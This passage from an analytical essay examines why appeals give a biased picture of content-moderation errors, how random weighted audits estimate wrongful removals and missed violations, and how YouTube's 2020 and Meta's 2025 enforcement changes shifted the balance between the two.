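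Default decisions also affect which cases are left to review. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Across all platforms, the Centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and overturned about 35% of them. That figure may be too low if platforms more readily supply evidence that supports them, or too high if they can't find the evidence in their clearest cases.

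The largest group of cases the Centre has reviewed involves posts that users reported as hate speech and platforms left up. The Centre overturned 1,006 of these decisions and upheld 427, an overturn rate of 70%. It judges posts by the platform's own rules, so the rate does measure errors in the sense used here. But that doesn't mean platforms get 70% of hate speech reports wrong, or even 70% of the reports they reject.

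Much of the reason is that campaign groups chose many of the posts. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about content left up came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech. Their cases probably account for most of the 1,433. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the reviewed cases from digiQ in Slovakia, 67% of those from Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium and 64% of those from the "Never Again" Association in Poland. These groups know the rules and look for posts that break them, in some cases to gather evidence of a wider problem. In March 2026, another group submitted hundreds of racist comments about a Champions League football match, and the Centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 it had reviewed.

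If a platform leaves up a million reported posts and only 2% of them break its rules, 20,000 violating posts remain. That is more than enough for campaigners to find 1,433 cases and be right about 70% of them. They could get the same result from a platform that was wrong about half of the million. The Centre's figures for individual platforms range from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok, but they don't support a ranking because different groups may focus on different platforms.

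Platforms don't always accept the Centre's reading of their rules. Its decisions aren't binding, and it knows of only a handful of cases from the three groups in which a platform carried out its decision. In the others, the platform rejected the decision or didn't reply. Some of the 1,006 may therefore reflect a disagreement about where the policy line falls, although silence is hardly evidence that the platform was right. Courthouse News reports that the Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, sees recurring failures across thousands of disputes but doesn't go as far as calling the platforms systematically noncompliant with the law. That seems fair, since a thousand confirmed failures, many of them in the same languages and against the same minorities, are good evidence of where a platform should look for problems but can't show how common those problems are.

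### Missed violations rarely reach an appeal

All the figures for removals have the advantage that someone knows about each removal and has a reason to object. When an agent leaves up a violating post, its author has no reason to complain, and nobody else gets a notice. The mistake reaches appeal only if a reader sees the post, recognises that it breaks a rule, reports it and then contests the platform's refusal to remove it.

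Some people drop out at each step. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study based on interviews with 25 people who report content, describes reporting as voluntary work. Users have to go through several screens and fit their concern under one of the platform's labels, and they may worry about their privacy. Someone who reports a stranger's post also has less at stake than someone who has lost an account. Some violations have no likely reporter, because members of a closed group may approve of the hateful posts in it, and people who believe a scam don't know there is anything to report.

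Few missed violations lead to appeals. In the earlier example, 1,000 wrongly removed posts led to 200 appeals. Suppose the agent also missed 1,000 violating posts. Readers report 100 of them, the platform removes 60 after a second look, and 5% of the people who reported the other 40 contest the decision, which makes two appeals. The agent made the same number of mistakes of each kind, but its wrongful removals produced 100 times as many appeals, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train an agent on appeals.

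Tumblr's figures are even more lopsided. In one half-year, it decided 7,423 appeals from users about their own content or accounts, but received only 153 from people who had reported someone else's. It classed 144 of the 153 as invalid because they didn't contest an earlier decision. Some, for example, were new reports. Tumblr approved one of the nine valid appeals. That is an overturn rate of 11%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to 48%. The rate also covers only the few people who persisted that far, so it can't show how often Tumblr misses violations.

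Organised groups can reverse the imbalance. Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 5,000 eligible disputes about posts that platforms had left up and only about 2,000 about posts they had removed. For hate speech, it reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave a post up and 77 to remove one. The balance depends heavily on who complains, so an analyst might conclude that over-removal was almost the only problem from Tumblr's appeals alone, or the opposite from the Centre's hate speech cases alone. Most of digiQ's disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. Similar posts in a language that no such group monitors could stay up without appearing in the figures.

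## Training on appeals, and correcting them with random audits

A developer might train the agent directly on appeals, because a platform receives them without extra effort and each comes with a ruling. The simplest way is to subtract a point whenever a reviewer overturns one of the agent's removals. This penalizes the agent only for wrongful removals that users successfully appeal, so it learns to avoid those more than other wrongful removals.

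### What a penalty for overturned removals teaches

If the reward consists only of a penalty for lost appeals, the best policy is to remove nothing, since an agent that removes nothing never loses an appeal. The reward also needs a penalty for missed violations. Suppose the developer penalizes each miss by one point and wants the same penalty for a wrongful removal, which would put the removal threshold at 0.5.

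Let a_w again be the share of wronged users who appeal and k the share of wrongful removals that reviewers keep in place. If each overturn costs P points, the agent's average cost for a wrongful removal is

effective c_O = P × a_w × (1 − k).

Suppose members of one community appeal 20% of wrongful removals, members of a second appeal 5%, and the reviewer never errs. The average appeal rate is 12.5%, so the developer sets P at 8 to bring the average penalty per wrongful removal to 1. In the first community the penalty averages 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the threshold rises to 0.62. In the second it averages 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, and the threshold falls to 0.29.

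Suppose each community writes the invented stream of 10,000 posts. In both communities, the agent removes the groups that score 0.9 and 0.6 when its threshold is 0.5. After training on overturns, it removes only the 0.9 group in the first community, but the 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 groups in the second.

| | Threshold of 0.5 for both | After training on overturns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongful removals, first community | 30 | 10 |
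| Wrongful removals, second community | 30 | 100 |
| Missed violations, both together | 160 | 160 |
| Expected overturns, both together | 7.5 | 7 |
| Total reward | −220 | −216 |

The agent's reward goes up even though wrongful removals nearly double and it catches no more violations. The usual statistics would also look fine, because 2% of removals are overturned in each community (2 of 100 and 5 of 250), although 10% of removals are wrong in the first and 40% in the second.

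The agent can often infer a user's community from language and subject matter, and the prompts that Liu and colleagues built at Meta also include the account's bio and stated country. A real model might miss a subtle difference in appeal rates, but it would easily learn a difference between two languages.

GRPO compares several answers to the same post, but a live post gets only one decision, so a developer would first have to turn appeal outcomes into labels, perhaps "harmless" for every overturned removal and "violating" for the rest. If an agent wrongly removes a kind of post that never breaks the rules, and one in five of the affected users wins an appeal, four in five of those posts would be labeled "violating". An agent trained on these labels, with equal penalties for wrongful removals and missed violations, would keep removing such posts. It could unlearn the mistake only if more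 than half of the affected users won their appeals.

### Delay, campaigns and deferential reviewers

Successful appeals can arrive long after the removal. The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU six months to complain. If a developer trains on last month's decisions and only half of the eventual reversals have come in, the agent receives half the intended total penalty for its wrongful removals. The shortfall is largest for new kinds of post, because all of their removals are recent.

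Policy changes distort the signal in the other direction. According to TSPA, platforms can judge an appeal under the current rules instead of those in force at the time of the removal. A platform that relaxes a rule may then overturn many earlier removals, and the agent would lose points for decisions that were correct when it made them.

An organised group could also exploit the reward by appealing every removal. Suppose a ring of scammers does this, and reviewers mistakenly reverse 10% of the correct removals. The agent then loses 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 points on average for removing one of the ring's scams, almost as much as the one point it loses for missing it. The threshold for removing posts that resemble the ring's rises to 0.98. If reviewers reversed 12.5% of correct removals, the agent would gain nothing by removing any of these posts. Some platforms automatically reject appeals from users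 who have abused the system, which would limit the damage.

Reviewers who defer to the first decision weaken the penalty for everyone. TSPA notes that some platforms deliberately make the second review resemble the first for consistency, which makes the original mistake more likely to survive. If reviewers uphold 90% of wrongful removals, the effective penalty in the second community drops from 0.4 to 0.04, and the agent removes posts that are only 4% likely to break a rule. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard against this. The first human reviewer labels each item without seeing the AI's verdict, and a more senior reviewer sees both verdicts only when they differ.

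The agent may learn little even from a correct reversal, because the reviewer often had more evidence. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studied appeals by online sellers in which a second reviewer could overturn a first reviewer's rejection. Many overturns followed checks that the first reviewer had skipped, such as looking up a supplier. A language model can't predict these overturns from the original evidence alone, and when trained to do so it tends to invent a plausible reason. Similarly, the seller of the hunting gear might win an appeal with a photograph of an empty rifle case. Penalizing the agent for that removal can improve its estimate of how likely posts worded like this one are to break the rules, but it still won't be able to tell which of them do.

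Du and colleagues therefore store past disagreements in a library, along with the checks that settled them. For a new appeal, their system retrieves similar cases and can request missing evidence instead of guessing. A language model alone agreed with human experts on 70.8% of appeals. Modelling the checks and allowing requests for information raised agreement to 87.5%, and adding the library raised it to 95.8%. Agreement was 96.3% after the system went live.

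The system learns from overturns without changing the model's parameters. Developers do not seem to have published a moderation model trained directly on appeal outcomes. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a nine-billion-parameter model for labelling content, leaves the use of user-appeals data to future versions. The harms described above are therefore predictions based on the reward, and nobody has yet measured them in a deployed agent.

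### Selective labels and apple tasting

Other fields have long had to learn from records shaped by past decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person. Released defendants are not a random sample, because judges also respond to things missing from the records, such as behaviour in the courtroom. An algorithm that looks accurate on released defendants could therefore do badly on the others.

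Their solution, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 comparable ones. The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and lets the algorithm choose ten more to detain. If fewer of the remaining 80 fail to return to court than of the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. The method needs judges who receive similar cases, and it can't evaluate the release of people whom even the lenient judge detained.

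"Apple tasting" is the corresponding problem for a system that learns as it goes. The name comes from a 1992 paper by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner on a packing line sees apples one at a time and can tell whether one is bad only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) compares this to spam filtering, where users can correct the filter's mistakes on messages that reach the inbox but rarely see the ones it has hidden.

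Learning is still possible under these conditions, but it can take many more mistakes. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* considers problems in which some rule in a known set is always right. If a learner with full feedback needs at most L mistakes to find the rule, a learner that sees only the tasted apples, and makes no random choices, can keep its mistakes over T apples to the order of

√(L · T · log T).

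On some problems, no such learner can do better. With L = 10 and a million apples, the formula gives roughly 12,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor, compared with 10 under full feedback.

In both problems, one action reveals the truth and the other hides it. A moderation agent gets some feedback from each action, but the feedback is incomplete and unequal: a removal may lead to an appeal, and a post left up may lead to a report, which happens much less reliably for many harms. Moderation also has an advantage. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done, but a removed post usually still exists, and an expert can judge it at any time. The platform doesn't have to leave up a suspected scam to learn whether it was one. (It does face the bail problem in full when it disables an account and wants to know what the owner would have posted next.)

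Statisticians can sometimes correct a selective sample by estimating each case's chance of having a label and giving more weight to labeled cases for which that chance was low. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states two assumptions under which this kind of data yields an exact estimate instead of a range. First, among cases with the same recorded data, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to what the label would be. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label.

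Appeals violate both assumptions. A seller who knows he has no rifle is more likely to appeal than one who has a rifle, and the platform can't tell the two apart from its records. Users who never hear about a removal have no chance of appealing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable for selective labels in general, because people decide some kinds of case the same way every time. A random audit meets both assumptions because the platform sets each item's chance of selection.

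### How to run the audit

An audit has five steps:

1. List every decision from the period, including the posts left up and the removals that nobody contested.
2. Give each item a known chance of selection, always above zero.
3. Draw the sample at random and record each selected item's chance.
4. Have experts label the items under the policy in force at the time, without showing them the agent's verdict or the result of any appeal.
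5. Count each error as one divided by the item's chance of selection, so that an error with a 1-in-50 chance stands for 50 errors.

If item i is selected for audit with probability π_i, the estimated number of errors is the sum of 1/π_i over the errors the experts found. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Suppose the agent removed 100,000 posts last month and experts audit 1,000 of them, each with a 1-in-100 chance of selection. They find 100 mistakes, which stand for 10,000 wrongful removals, or 10%. The 95% margin is

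1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.019,

or about 1.9 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many labels. Far fewer are enough to expose the problem in the two communities above. An audit of 500 removals from each would find about 10% wrong in the first and 40% in the second, with margins of about 2.6 and 4.3 points.

Missed violations are much harder to count. Suppose the agent left up 10 million posts, of which 0.1% break the rules. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten violations, and finding ten is consistent with a true total of about 4,800 to 18,400. The agent made 90,000 correct removals, so its recall could be from 83% to 95%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate that estimating a 0.1% rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 random labels, and estimating it to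 within a tenth takes 384,000.

The sample therefore has to favour posts that are more likely to be violations. Suppose a second model gives 100,000 of the 10 million posts a high score, and this group contains 90% of the misses. An audit of 10,000 posts might look like this:

| | Posts left up | Audited | Violations found | Each stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High score | 100,000 | 2,000 | 180 | 50 | 9,000 |
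| Low score | 9,900,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 1,238 | 1,238 |

The estimate is 10,238 misses, and the true number is 10,000. The 95% margin of error for this design is about 2,500 misses, compared with 6,200 for a plain random sample of the same size. A plain random sample would need about 60,000 labels to get the smaller margin. The margin is approximate, because finding one more miss in the low-scoring group would raise the estimate by 1,238.

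The gain depends mostly on how many of the misses are in the high-scoring group. If that group contained only 60% of them, the same 10,000 labels would be worth about 19,000 random ones. Wei and colleagues found similarly modest savings. In a simulation on news comments, the best version of the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling, and on six Reddit communities it needed between 15% and 42% fewer. The agent's own score is a poor choice for finding misses, since many of them are posts that it confidently scored too low. A different model or user reports may identify misses that the agent's score does not.

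A bad score makes the audit less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights undo its effect on the selection. One weighted sample can also provide several estimates. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use a single daily sample to make separate estimates by country, part of the site and age of content.

Outsiders can do some of this auditing too. Wei and colleagues sampled visible comments from the six Reddit communities, estimated how many contained personal attacks, and compared that with the number of comments moderators had removed. They found that moderators removed at most about 10% of personal attacks on r/politics and 84% on r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers couldn't check the removed comments and assumed that all of them were personal attacks. The r/legaladvice figure is probably inflated, since moderators there also remove many comments for being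 off topic.

### Keeping the labels trustworthy

An audit's accuracy depends on its expert labels. Real violations can be so rare among left-up posts that even a few wrong labels outnumber them, so a second expert should check at least every "violating" label. Mixing removed and left-up posts in one queue also helps, because an auditor who sees only removals knows the agent removed every post, which could influence their labels.

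*Case as Judge* (2026) used tight controls on labelling. Twenty senior moderators labelled an initial set of cases over five rounds, and a random 10% of the labels in each round went through double-blind review. The developers accepted a batch only if agreement exceeded 95%.

Reviewers may agree closely and still be wrong because they all misread the policy in the same way. To catch such errors, policy specialists at Pinterest maintain a reference set of labelled items for testing reviewers and language models (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*). Reviewers who agree with one another but not with the reference set probably share a misunderstanding, and retraining them on that point may fix it. The set deliberately contains a larger share of rare and difficult items than the platform does, so it can't be used to estimate the platform's error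 rate.

### Getting more from each expert label

Expert labels are expensive, while a second AI model could review every removal. At Pinterest, labelling by language model takes about a fifteenth of the time of human review and costs less than a tenth as much. The model will make mistakes, but the audit can measure them and subtract their effect:

estimate = share of all removals the model calls wrong + average of (expert label − model label) in the audit,

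where each label is 1 for a wrongful removal and 0 for a correct one. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the model flags 14% of the 100,000 removals as wrong. Among the 1,000 audited removals, it flags 90 of the 100 mistakes the experts found and another 50 removals that the experts consider correct. It therefore overestimates the error rate by four points, and the corrected estimate is 14% − 4% = 10%. The margin of error shrinks from 1.9 to 1.5 points, as if the experts had audited about 1,500 removals.

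For missed violations, the method's combined estimate can be less precise than the audit alone. This happens, for example, if 0.1% of the posts left up are violating and the model catches 70% of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless posts. Refined versions give the model's labels less weight when they are noisy, which in this case would save about 30% of the expert labels.

Doubly robust estimation applies the same principle to more kinds of evidence. It starts with a predicted chance of error for every decision, which can draw on appeals and reports as well as a model's verdict. For each audited decision, it then adds the difference between the expert label and the prediction, weighted by the inverse of that decision's chance of being audited. The estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or the audit chances are right. The platform knows the audit chances, so poor predictions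 make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

Appeal results improve the estimate only slightly here. If 20% of wronged users and 2% of the others appeal, and the reviewer is always right, using the appeal results cuts the margin of error on the 10% estimate from 1.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The gain is small because users appeal only 4% of removals.

Every method relies on some assumptions. If experts skip the hardest items, or can't open posts that users have since deleted, those items' real chance of selection is lower than the recorded one. The predictions must come from a model that did not train on the same audit labels, or they will look more accurate than they are. Weighting also can't correct a misreading of the policy that the agent and the experts share.

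### Putting the audit into the reward

The same weights can correct the agent's training. A developer can multiply each audited post's advantage by the severity of the error and by the inverse of the post's chance of being audited. This multiplication comes after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel the weights. The audited posts then influence training in proportion to the decisions they represent, whether or not anyone complained.

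The weights can be very uneven, though. In the example above, the single violation from the low-scoring group would count about 25 times as much as a violation from the high-scoring group, and a few such posts could dominate an update. Capping the largest weights makes training more stable but biases it back towards the kinds of post that the second model already finds.

A platform that has calibrated scores can avoid this by using the audit to recalibrate them, separately for each community if necessary, and then applying the intended threshold. In the two-community example, this would restore the threshold of 0.5 for both without retraining the agent. Either way, the developer should keep part of each audit out of training to measure the result.

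### Meta's sampled precision

Meta already audits its removals in this way. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff review samples of the content it has acted on and label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles disagreements. Meta then reports precision as a 95% range. For example, a precision of 98% to 99% would mean that, on average, 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items it acted on broke the rules.

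Meta uses these figures in the harm-by-harm estimates of wrongful removals described earlier, because a single overall figure would be misleading. Each quarter, it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If precision were 99% on 300 million spam removals and 80% on 8 million removals for violence and incitement, the agent would make 3 million mistakes on spam and 1.6 million on violence and incitement. Overall precision would be 98.5%, and applying that figure to violence and incitement would give only about 120,000 mistakes.

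Meta acknowledges that its labellers sometimes err and that its precision measure covers most but not all of its enforcement actions. Precision doesn't account for missed violations, so a platform could reach 99% by removing only the most blatant violations. Meta estimates the prevalence of violating content from separate samples of views, but it can give only an upper limit for violations that people rarely see.

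The EU's reporting template asks platforms for the precision and recall of automated removals and for the method behind them, but doesn't require a random sample. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that a platform could count every decision that nobody overturned as accurate. It could then improve its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

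### What appeals are still good for

The audit of 1,000 removals finds 100 people whose posts the agent wrongly removed. The other 9,900 people it wronged can get their posts back only by appealing.

Appeals are also a good source of difficult examples. TSPA notes that people who appeal usually believe they broke no rule, so their cases are more likely to be mistakes. A platform can have experts relabel overturned removals without seeing the outcome, then add the results to the training set. Because these posts are unrepresentative, the platform should use the audit to decide how much weight to give them.

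Appeals may reveal a sudden fault before an audit does. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy shows that the number of appeals stayed level while the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy infers that wrongful removals increased at least somewhat, but cannot tell by how much, because some people and groups are much more likely to appeal than others.

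Agarwal and colleagues show how appeals can sometimes prove that a platform missed its own target. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, there were at least as many wrongful removals as reversals, no matter who appeals. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, and then reverses 47,000 of a million. If those reversals were all correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. The breach can show up before the last appeal is decided, because the count passes 3% of removals after about 64% of the reversals.

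Confirmed reports do the same for misses. If the platform made a million removals and later took down 140,000 other posts that it had wrongly left up, its recall for that period was below 88%, provided the million includes every removal of violating content.

A low count proves nothing in either case, because people may not have complained. The first check also needs a target that the platform set in advance and independently of its appeals, but the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to declare one.

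## Platforms that changed the balance between the two errors

Two large platforms have openly accepted more of one error to reduce the other. YouTube accepted more over-removal in spring 2020, and Meta accepted more under-enforcement from January 2025. They did this by changing removal thresholds, the use of human reviewers and, in Meta's case, some of the rules. Neither changed a training reward, but new reward weights would push an agent's decisions in the same directions.

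### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube normally uses software to find suspect videos and people to judge them. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (August 2020). When the pandemic cut the number of reviewers at work, YouTube let the software remove more videos without review, which meant taking down more harmless ones. The alternative was to enforce only as much as the remaining reviewers could handle and miss more violations. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

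| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Reinstated as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The removal counts come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*, the appeals from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatements from The Verge Today. YouTube wrote in its post that removals more than doubled, but these counts rose by 87%. Uploaders may have appealed some of the reinstated videos in an earlier quarter.

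Reinstatements probably account for only a small part of the extra wrongful removals, since so few uploaders appeal. The millions of videos that reviewers usually clear are a better guide to how many there were. The post doesn't include the number of these that YouTube removed without review in the second quarter, but if it was one million, YouTube wrongly removed at least six times as many videos as it reinstated.

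A platform that loses its reviewers may remove more posts even if its weights stay the same, so the rise in removals doesn't by itself show that YouTube put more weight on missed violations. In the invented stream of 10,000 posts, taking away a perfect reviewer raises removals from 180 to 250 with the weights unchanged, and wrongful removals account for nearly all of the increase. YouTube's decision to accept lower accuracy on extremism and child safety is better evidence that it weighed missed violations more heavily in those areas.

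YouTube also reduced the harm of each wrongful removal (c_O), which helps to justify removing more videos. It stopped issuing strikes (penalties that count against a channel) for videos removed without human review, unless it had very high confidence in the decision, and it assigned extra staff to appeals.

Tubefilter reports that YouTube later brought more human moderators back. The August post doesn't estimate how many violating videos stayed up in either quarter, so it can't show how much harm the extra removals prevented.

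### What Meta changed in January 2025

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a move in the other direction in a video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025). Meta's filters had scanned for every kind of violation, but they would now focus on illegal and severe ones, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters took anything down. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026) lists terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams among the harms that its automated systems still look for.

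Requiring more confidence raises the removal threshold, as a higher c_O would. Relying on reports changes which posts get a decision, so a lesser violation that nobody reports stays up whatever score the filter would have given it. Relying on reports also tends to raise the base rate of violations among the posts Meta judges, which can improve precision without any gain in skill.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how it carried out the change in the United States. Meta audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. It raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It also gave some classifiers additional signals, which can reduce one error without increasing the other. Meta made an exception for teenagers by continuing to hide bullying from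 them before anyone reports it, which in effect puts more weight on missed harm when the viewer is young.

In its January announcement, Meta also loosened its rules on immigration and gender and ended its limits on recommending political posts. These changes make the later figures harder to interpret, because they affect what counts as a violation and what people see.

### Meta's figures since the change

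The table combines the first-quarter report, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and Meta's enforcement report for the first half of 2026. Despite its title, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, published in March 2026, covers late 2025. The prevalence figures are for Facebook.

| Period | Published | Wrongful removals | Violent and graphic content | Bullying and harassment |
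|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Q4 2024 | May 2025 | One to two in ten removals in December may have been wrong, leaving aside mass spam attacks | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | May 2025 | US mistakes down by half since Q4 2024 | about 0.09% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Q2 2025 | August 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% on a weekly basis since the effort began | increased | little change |
| Q3 2025 | December 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | increased |
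| Q4 2025 | March 2026 | Rate steady, but a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives | 0.15–0.16% | little change |
| Q2 2026 | Second half of 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | little change |

By these figures, Meta made fewer wrongful removals. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled, from about 650 to about 2,050 views per million, while the prevalence of bullying content rose much less.

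Meta still makes many mistakes. It counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. That is over 570,000 a day across the two platforms. In its own summary, Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, which is also true because people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter.

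### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

If a platform removes half as many posts and the same share of those removals are mistaken, it makes half as many mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in late 2024 to 366 million in early 2025. Removals for hateful conduct fell to 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018. Meta didn't explain how it calculated the 50% cut in mistakes it reported, so it isn't clear how much of the cut came from removing fewer posts. Social Media Today makes the same objection to the third-quarter figures.

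Precision partly answers the objection, since it doesn't improve just because a platform removes less. But it usually improves when a platform raises its threshold. In the invented stream, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts precision from 60% to 80% with no gain in skill, while recall falls from 75% to 60%. A higher threshold could also partly explain Meta's figures.

It is unclear how much precision has risen since 2024. If one to two in ten removals were wrong in December 2024, precision was between 80% and 90%, so the later figure of just over 90% on Facebook could be a large gain or almost none. The two figures may also cover different removals. The December estimate excluded mass spam attacks, while Meta says only that its newer measure covers the majority of enforcement actions. If the newer measure includes more spam, and spam is easy to identify, precision would look higher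 even if moderation had not improved.

Suppose the share of US removals that were wrong fell from 15% to 10%. A 75% cut in mistakes would then mean that removals fell by about 62%, so most of the improvement would have come from removing less content. The comparison between late 2025 and mid-2026 is more reliable because Meta reports the same measure at both dates. Facebook's precision hardly changed, while the share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell from at most 13% to about 8%.

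Quarterly averages can also hide short failures, such as the bug in late 2025, which Meta says only lasted "a very brief period". If false positives doubled for one week out of 13, users would face twice the usual risk of a wrongful removal that week, but the quarter's total would rise by only about 8%, which might look like ordinary variation.

The largest gap in the figures is recall. For each policy area, Meta publishes prevalence, the amount of content it acted on, the amount people appealed, the amount it restored, and a "proactive rate", which is the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before anyone reported it. According to Social Media Today, this rate fell by 20% for bullying over three quarters, which confirms that Meta now relies more on reports. But the rate leaves out every violation Meta never acted on, so it can't replace recall. The recall of 0.52 that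 Facebook reported to the EU covers a single half-year, so it can't show whether recall fell after the change.

Judging the trade-off requires estimating how many extra violations Meta missed for each wrongful removal it avoided. Meta measures prevalence in views and mistakes in posts, so dividing one by the other doesn't give that ratio.

### Why prevalence moved

Prevalence is the closest public measure of what Meta misses. SMEX (2025) argues that prevalence understates the problem, partly because a company that looks for fewer violations will detect fewer. That is a fair criticism of removal counts, but it is weak when applied to prevalence, because Meta estimates prevalence by labelling samples of content, regardless of what its filters caught.

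SMEX's other objection, that Meta changed the rules, is much stronger. In its defense, Meta says the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025, but a stable figure under a looser rule is compatible with a considerable increase under the old one. Suppose the new hateful conduct policy permits 30% of what the old one banned. If measured prevalence and the mix of posts then stay the same, views of content that the old policy banned have risen by 43% (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The objection is weaker for bullying, which Engadget notes is a separate category from the rewritten hate speech rules, and for violent and graphic content, which is also a separate category.

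Meta has given a different explanation almost every time the violent-content figure moved. It attributed the rise in early 2025 to people sharing more such content and to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. In the second quarter it blamed the changes made to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to limit the increase, including improving enforcement guidance. In the third quarter it pointed mainly to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. The figure fell in the fourth quarter after Meta adjusted its detection technology, then rose again in 2026, which Meta attributed to "real world events".

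Meta's summaries give no figure for the second quarter of 2025, so we can't tell how much of the rise in prevalence from 0.09% to almost 0.20% came from looser enforcement and how much from stricter labelling. Looser enforcement very probably accounts for some of it, because Meta blamed the changes made to reduce mistakes even though it had reason to prefer another explanation, and prevalence fell again when it adjusted detection. The total increase since 2024 is still a poor estimate of the policy's effect.

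The baseline wasn't stable either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training for labellers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) reported that adjustments to detection had lowered the prevalence of nudity on Facebook and Instagram and raised that of violent content on Instagram.

Changes in labelling could also affect precision. If retraining makes reviewers more likely to label a post as violating, both measured prevalence and the share of removals judged correct rise. Meta says only that the new procedures affected prevalence, but if the same reviewers or guidance also produced the labels for removed posts, some of the reported precision would reflect the new labelling.

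Meta may have changed its measurement method again in 2026. In March, it said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. In those reports, the prevalence of violent content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, reaching 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Wars or other violent events could plausibly have raised both figures, but so could a labeller that wrongly flagged an extra 0.05% of harmless views. Most other categories stayed level, so such an error would have to be specific to violent content. Meta could settle the question by labelling the same samples with both the old and new methods and publishing both results.

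### Tests from outside the company

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published an analysis of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party. It compared the six months before Meta's change with the six months after. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) and Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) report the counts, from which the rates below follow:

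| | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | | |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

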